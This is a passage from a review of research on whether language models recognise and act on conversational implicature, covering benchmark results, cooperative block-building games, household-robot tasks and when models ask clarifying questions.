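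Earlier work on "some" suggests how much the method may have helped people recognise the implicature. The 46 items come from a collection of telephone utterances that ordinary people rated for Degen's *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures using corpora*, and the strength of the implicature varied widely. *Rates of scalar inferences beyond 'some'*, by Breheny, Sun and Tian, summarises Degen's result: "some" did not convey "not all" in about half of the 1,363 utterances. In ImplicatureX, people recognised the implicature in every item. The researchers may have chosen clear cases, but the practice and the relative scale probably contributed.

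### Did the caller mean it?

People write the answer key for natural conversation by reading transcripts, and they can find implicatures that the speaker never intended. For example, the caller who lives close to the golf course goes on to say that the house is taking up time, so perhaps she meant all along that she would like to play but can't. If so, a model that didn't infer that she plays golf was closer to her meaning than the answer key is.

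Burton-Roberts thinks this problem affects cancellation in general. If a speaker intended to implicate something, she can't undo that intention. If she didn't, there was no implicature to cancel, and her later remark only clarifies what she meant. Burton-Roberts makes an exception for generalised implicatures such as "not all", which can arise from the wording whether or not the speaker intends them. Flouting produces particularised implicatures, so on this view a speaker can't cancel what she conveys by flouting a maxim.

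Philosophers disagree about whether the passer-by in Grice's garage example can take back the implied meaning that the garage is open. Blome-Tillmann, in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, thinks the passer-by can add that the garage is closed at this time of day. Burton-Roberts finds it unacceptable to add that it closed down last year. Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, replies that cancellation was meant as a thought experiment for linguists who want to classify a meaning, not as a description of something speakers do, so the speaker's intentions don't matter to it. Walczak also points out that Grice didn't think passing the test proved that a meaning was a conversational implicature.

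A test of hearers doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it should separate two kinds of withdrawal. In the first, the hearer misread the speaker's intention, as Leslie learns when Jane reveals that she didn't hear the question. When the speaker remembers that C must be done by now, the hearer had understood her correctly, and only the facts about C have changed. ImplicatureX scores both kinds the same way, but a model could handle the remark about C by working out who still needs help, without considering what the speaker meant.

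### Missing the implicature or failing to drop it

A model can get a low belief-update score because it never recognised the implicature, or because it recognised the implicature but didn't drop it when the speaker took it back. We can use the published percentages to separate these cases by counting only the implicatures that each model recognised.

| | Constructed: recognised, out of 144 | Of these, belief then fell | Natural: recognised, out of 50 | Of these, belief then fell |
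|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 131 | 130 (99%) | 39 | 36 (92%) |
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 111 | 110 (99%) | 21 | 20 (95%) |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 116 | 110 (95%) | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 111 | 95 (86%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |

Once Qwen had accepted an implicature, it lowered its belief about as reliably as people did when the speaker took it back, even in natural conversation. GPT-5.4 came close on constructed items, despite losing marks for ties. In natural conversation, Llama lowered its belief in only 60% of the implicatures it had recognised. The two models with reasoning therefore had more trouble recognising natural implicatures than giving them up. These counts don't show how far the beliefs fell, so some of the successes may be trivial.

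The drop from constructed to natural conversation also holds despite the problems with the scale, because it compares each model with itself. Recognition fell by 17 to 37 points among the largest or newest models and by 13 among people. Item length doesn't seem to explain the drop, since length was at most weakly related to the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B gave. Cao and colleagues found a similar drop with newer models when they moved from constructed items to television dialogue.

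The exact figures are less stable. Kou and colleagues reran ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B without reasoning and got a cancellation score of 46% on the "some" items. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had reported 83% for the same model. One possible reason is that Kou and colleagues counted the model's written answers, which can stay "True" even when the probability of answering "True" falls. With full reasoning, the model's cancellation score rose to 94%, but its recognition score fell from 100% to 65%. A model that answered "False" more often overall would show both changes, even if it understood the speaker no better.

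Kou and colleagues also tested a case in which the speaker takes nothing back, but the implicature depends on whether the speaker has checked everything, as in the pizza experiment. A panel of annotators drew this distinction in all 24 scenarios they checked. Most models made little use of what the speaker knew. In Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the speaker's knowledge changed the share of answers that reflected the implicature by only 4 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it changed that share by 84 points with little reasoning and by 63 with more.

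## Can models act on what a partner means in a shared task?

Most of the tests so far ask a model what a speaker meant, usually with the possible answers written in advance. A household robot that hears "It's cold in here" has to decide whether to close an open window, with no list of options and no question hinting at a hidden meaning. Acting on a remark is a different kind of evidence from choosing an interpretation, because a misread intention shows in the result.

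A model's actions are also imperfect evidence of what it understood. A model can understand a request and still fail because it plans badly or loses track of where things are. It can also do the right thing without working out what its partner meant, for example if it closes every open window whenever the room is cold.

### Guessing a number from a clue

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses one of the simplest shared tasks, a guessing game. A speaker knows a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a short clue. One person gave the clue "Early winter" for 70, and people who read it guessed 76 on average. A good guesser considers why the speaker didn't just say "winter", much as listeners in the Rational Speech Act model compare a remark with what the speaker could have said instead.

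The researchers recruited 708 people and collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues. The largest models guessed about as close to the target as people did. The average guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated above 0.9 with people's, though the model's guesses varied less.

Models did less well at giving clues to people. When Qwen3-32B wrote clues without reasoning, human listeners missed the target by an average of 15.5 points. The average miss was 11.6 points when the model reasoned first and the researchers favoured clues that a simulated listener would interpret correctly. It was 9.0 points with human clues, although these were probably the best of several for each number.

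As the listener, Qwen3-32B missed by 6.8 points with its own best clues and by 9.9 with the human clues. Two copies of a model can evidently interpret each other's clues better than people can, so success between them doesn't guarantee success with a human partner.

### Requests that leave something out

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests whether models can help someone collect a gem from behind locked doors. In one scenario, the person walks to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door also blocks the way to the gem, so a good helper brings the red and yellow keys. The test has 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions.

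GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 human participants, but only when the prompt included seven examples of the required reasoning. The human participants had seen just two worked problems, so the models may have used the examples to learn the kind of inference this game requires.

*TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) judges a model by the state of a simulated home after the model has acted. In the paper's example, a grandmother says that rain is coming into her office and that her grandson is about to call. She asks, "Can you get my cup and the small table ready in there?" The robot should close the window, wipe the table, wash the cup and only then put the cup on the table.

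To help models with such requests, Li and colleagues built a program that picks out the relevant objects, lists the goals and adds fixed household rules, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. With the program, the small model Qwen3.5-9B became competitive with GPT-5 working without it. But a robot that follows such a rule will wipe the table whether or not the grandmother meant it to, so a correct result can come from the rule alone, just as a correct multiple-choice answer can come from a shortcut. To tell the difference, testers would need homes where a fixed rule is wrong, for instance because she has opened the window to air the room after a spill.

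Models can also fail badly at such tasks. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah et al., 2026) tested four models on 400 household episodes in which a simulated person does several things and then asks a robot for help. A model succeeded if it identified the right object within seven steps. The ranges in the table cover two methods, one that reasons about the person's goal before acting and one that adds generated descriptions and pictures of the scene.

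| What the robot has to do | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a literal request | 81–83% | 20–22% |
| Infer the goal from the person's earlier actions | 18% | 6–10% |
| Also work out what the wording implies | 7–8% | 4% |
| Handle a request that remains ambiguous | 7–8% | 4% |

Neither method was reliably better. Most of GPT-5's drop came when it had to infer a goal from someone's behaviour, before the wording added any difficulty. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't tell from the scores how far GPT-5 is from human performance. Each model also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person who heard "hand me the dusty one" in a room with several dusty things could ask which one.

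### Three directors and a builder

VanderHoeven and colleagues studied a task in which no participant can succeed without understanding the others. Three directors each see one side of a target structure, made of coloured blocks stacked up to three layers high on a three-by-three grid. A builder, who sees only the board and the directors' messages, has to reconstruct the structure. Language models play all four roles.

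A game lasts 20 turns. In each turn, the builder reads the directors' messages, then places a block, removes one or asks for clarification. Some games start with an empty board, and others start with one or two layers or one director's wall already in place.

The researchers gave the builder one of three prompts. The literal prompt told it to "Read each director's message at face value". The pragmatic prompt told it to infer what it could and to consider which director was most informative, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the talk was focused on the task, and whether any words were unclear. These questions correspond to Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. The third prompt gave no advice on interpretation.

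Each turn got a score from 0 to 6. An illegal move, such as placing a block with nothing under it, scored 0, and a request for clarification scored 1. A legal move scored 2, plus up to one point for each of the following:

- The move was right for the target structure.
- It was right for the director's own view.
- The rest of the board had no errors, with a smaller penalty for errors left over from much earlier turns.
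- The messages agreed on the move, according to another language model.

A builder can therefore get 2 points for a legal move that no director wanted.

### What communication costs

Before hiding any information, VanderHoeven and colleagues measured how well the models could do with all of it. The boards started about 30% complete.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1-mini, final completion | GPT-5.4-mini, final completion |
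|---|---|---|
| One builder who sees all three sides | 92% | 93% |
| Three directors and a builder, all of whom see all three sides | 40% | 46% |

The task itself is evidently not too hard for these models. But the need to communicate doesn't explain the whole drop, because the lone builder also got a list of three legal moves each turn, which the simulator had worked out from the target. Misunderstanding can't fully explain the drop either, because the builder in the team could see every side and didn't need the messages to know what to build.

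When each director saw only one side, the teams made even less progress. The next table shows the average percentage-point rise in completion over 40 games per condition. Some builders could use a tool that interpreted each message separately and estimated how much closer that message would bring the board to the target.

| Builder's prompt | All GPT-4.1-mini, with tool | Without | GPT-5.4-mini directors, GPT-4.1-mini builder, with tool | Without | All GPT-5.4-mini, with tool | Without |
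|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 2.5 |

With the tool, the pragmatic prompt gave the best result for every team. When GPT-4.1-mini filled all four roles, the pragmatic prompt's lead over the prompt without advice was borderline statistically significant. When GPT-5.4-mini filled the director roles, the GPT-4.1-mini builder gained almost nothing from the pragmatic prompt. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that GPT-4.1-mini interprets messages rather literally by default, and that GPT-5.4-mini writes messages that a literal listener can follow.

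There is little evidence for this. Without the tool, all three teams did worse with the pragmatic prompt than with no advice. The researchers also tried two rewordings of the prompts on six structures with GPT-4.1-mini. With one, the pragmatic builder gained 6.8 points and the literal builder 4.5, but with the other, the literal builder gained more, 9.3 points to 4.8.

The tool helped more consistently, but its estimates seem to depend on the target, which the builder isn't supposed to know. If so, a builder could discard a false message because its estimate is low, without understanding what the director meant.

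People usually succeed at the physical version of this task. In Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, nine of ten groups succeeded, averaging about seven minutes, 190 utterances and 33 block moves. The groups could point as well as speak, and they had no 20-turn limit. In one exchange, a director says only "The long", and the builder asks about colours until he knows which block to remove. The models had far less opportunity to clarify instructions this way, so their low scores don't show how they compare with people under equal conditions.

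### When is an instruction fully actionable?

VanderHoeven and colleagues also present a theorem, that an instruction in this kind of task is fully actionable if and only if it follows all of Grice's maxims. They represent a message, a director's view and the board as sets of facts, and set two conditions:

1. Everything the message states is true of the director's view, and at least one fact in it isn't yet true of the board.
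2. The listener can recover everything the director needs to convey, which they define as the following ratio being equal to 1:

|message ∩ view| / |message ∪ (view − board)|

The numerator is the number of stated facts that are true of the director's view. The denominator is the number of all stated facts, plus any unstated facts in the director's view that the board doesn't yet show.

Suppose a director sees four blocks. The bottom layer has a red block on the left, a blue one in the middle and a green one on the right, and a yellow block sits on top of the red one. Only the red block is on the board so far, so the director still has three facts to convey.

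| The message states | First condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Blue is in the middle | Met | 1/3 |
| Blue is in the middle, green is on the right, and yellow is above the left-hand block | Met | 3/3 = 1 |
| Red is on the left, and blue is in the middle | Met | 2/4 = 1/2 |
| Red is on the left | Not met (nothing new) | 1/4 |
| Orange is in the middle | Not met (false) | 0/4 = 0 |

The first message gives a builder who moves one block per turn exactly what they need, but its ratio is only 1/3. To reach 1, the director must state everything missing from the board. This is a very strong reading of Quantity, since Grice asks only for as much information as the exchange requires at that point. In the full proof, the researchers also exclude facts the director stated in earlier turns. A director can then reach 1 by supplying the last missing fact, but the earlier, incomplete messages still stay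 below 1. The ratio also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if the director mentions the red block, which everyone can already see.

The link to Grice depends on how the researchers define the maxims, and for Quality, Relation and Quantity, the theorem restates those definitions. They define Quality as stating only facts that are true of the director's view, and Relation as stating at least one fact that isn't yet on the board. Together, these two definitions are the first condition. Their version of Quantity requires the message to include all the missing facts and nothing outside the director's view, which is what makes the ratio 1.

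The ratio doesn't fully work for Manner, because the researchers treat an ambiguous message as stating the facts in all of its readings. Suppose only the blue and green blocks are missing, and a director's instruction could mean either. The message then contains two facts and both are true, so the ratio is 2/2 and the message counts as fully actionable, although the builder can't tell which block the director meant. Ambiguity lowers the ratio only if one of the readings is false of the director's view.

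The formula also excludes implicature, because it counts only what a message entails. If a director says "Now do the same on the right", and the builder correctly infers that this includes the colour, the formula still counts the colour as left out unless the words entail it.

### Results by maxim

The researchers use the theorem to predict that breaches of Quality and Relation will lead to failed moves, because the message has no valid target. They predict that breaches of Quantity and Manner will lead to legal but incorrect moves.

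| Maxim | What counted as a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wrong colour, size or layer | The more of the three a director got right, the more often moves succeeded |
| Relation | An instruction about a wall that was already complete | Successful moves fell from 73% to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini as builder, and from 82% to 65% with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Quantity | A longer message | Almost no correlation with the 0–6 score for either builder (−0.01) |
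| Manner | Two instructions in one message | 98% to 100% of removals succeeded with or without the breach |

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that breaches of Quality are the most harmful, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. The results fit the predicted split, but the rules of the game explain some of that split. A director who wants another block on a finished wall is often asking for an illegal move, but a builder can legally place a block of the wrong colour, so a false message needn't lead to a failed move.

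The measures of Quantity and Manner are also weak. For Quantity, long messages can be full of useful detail, and with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder, they failed slightly less often than other messages in the pooled results for all directors. For Manner, two clear instructions in one message aren't obscure, and the builder can follow either one.

The newer builder, GPT-5.4-mini, coped better with poor messages. It scored between 0 and 1 on 9% of its moves, compared with 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models scored between 5 and 6, the highest range, on about a quarter of their moves. The newer model made a legal move more often, but it was not much more likely to make exactly the right one.

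These breaches are mostly accidental, so a builder who places the right block despite a wrong description has repaired a mistake, not recovered an implicature. A director would flout Quality in Grice's sense if they saw the builder put a block in an absurd place and said "Perfect, don't change a thing", expecting the builder to remove it. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle bad instructions than of whether they understand deliberate flouting.

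### Better messages, worse buildings

A team's result can also be a poor guide to how well each member communicates. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used the same block task to compare 15 models as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. Another language model rated the directors' private reasoning and their messages. Proprietary models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 got higher ratings than small open models on both, but their teams averaged less progress (0.39 against 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1).

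Nath and colleagues trace this to the removal of blocks. Directors who made good use of what only they could see tended to ask for more corrections, and the team spent its turns taking blocks off. Excess removals accounted for about 61% of the variation in progress among the 15 models.

The set-up may have favoured weaker directors, though. The builder chose from up to five moves that the simulator had already checked against the target, so it could make progress even with vague messages. We would need the same builder's score with silent directors to know how much the directors contributed.

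### Knowing when to ask

A listener who is unsure what a partner means can ask. *When Contextual Inference Fails* tested whether models do this when asking is worthwhile. A speaker tells the model to build a red stack of three blocks, then a yellow stack, without giving the second stack's height. The natural inference is that it should match the first. This kind of inference is always right with a speaker called Pia, but it is wrong for eight of the twelve incomplete instructions given by another speaker, Lisa.

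The model gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 5 for each question it asks. We can use these rules to calculate what each strategy would score on the incomplete instructions, assuming the model makes the natural inference when it doesn't ask and always builds correctly after an answer.

| Strategy | With Pia | With Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
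| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

A model has to learn from feedback that Lisa is unreliable, so it can't quite reach 180. But none of the three models came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average. In a version without scores or answers, half of the human participants asked at least one question. Those who did asked Pia on 28% of trials and Lisa on 37%, so they distinguished between the speakers, though not sharply.

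Yet GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that adjusted their confidence to the speaker. In separate sessions without questions, it was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa on a four-point scale. It didn't act on such a difference when it could have asked her a question. It may have misjudged whether asking was worth the 5-point penalty, rather than misjudging the speaker, since asking is worthwhile only if the chance of building the wrong thing is above one in four.
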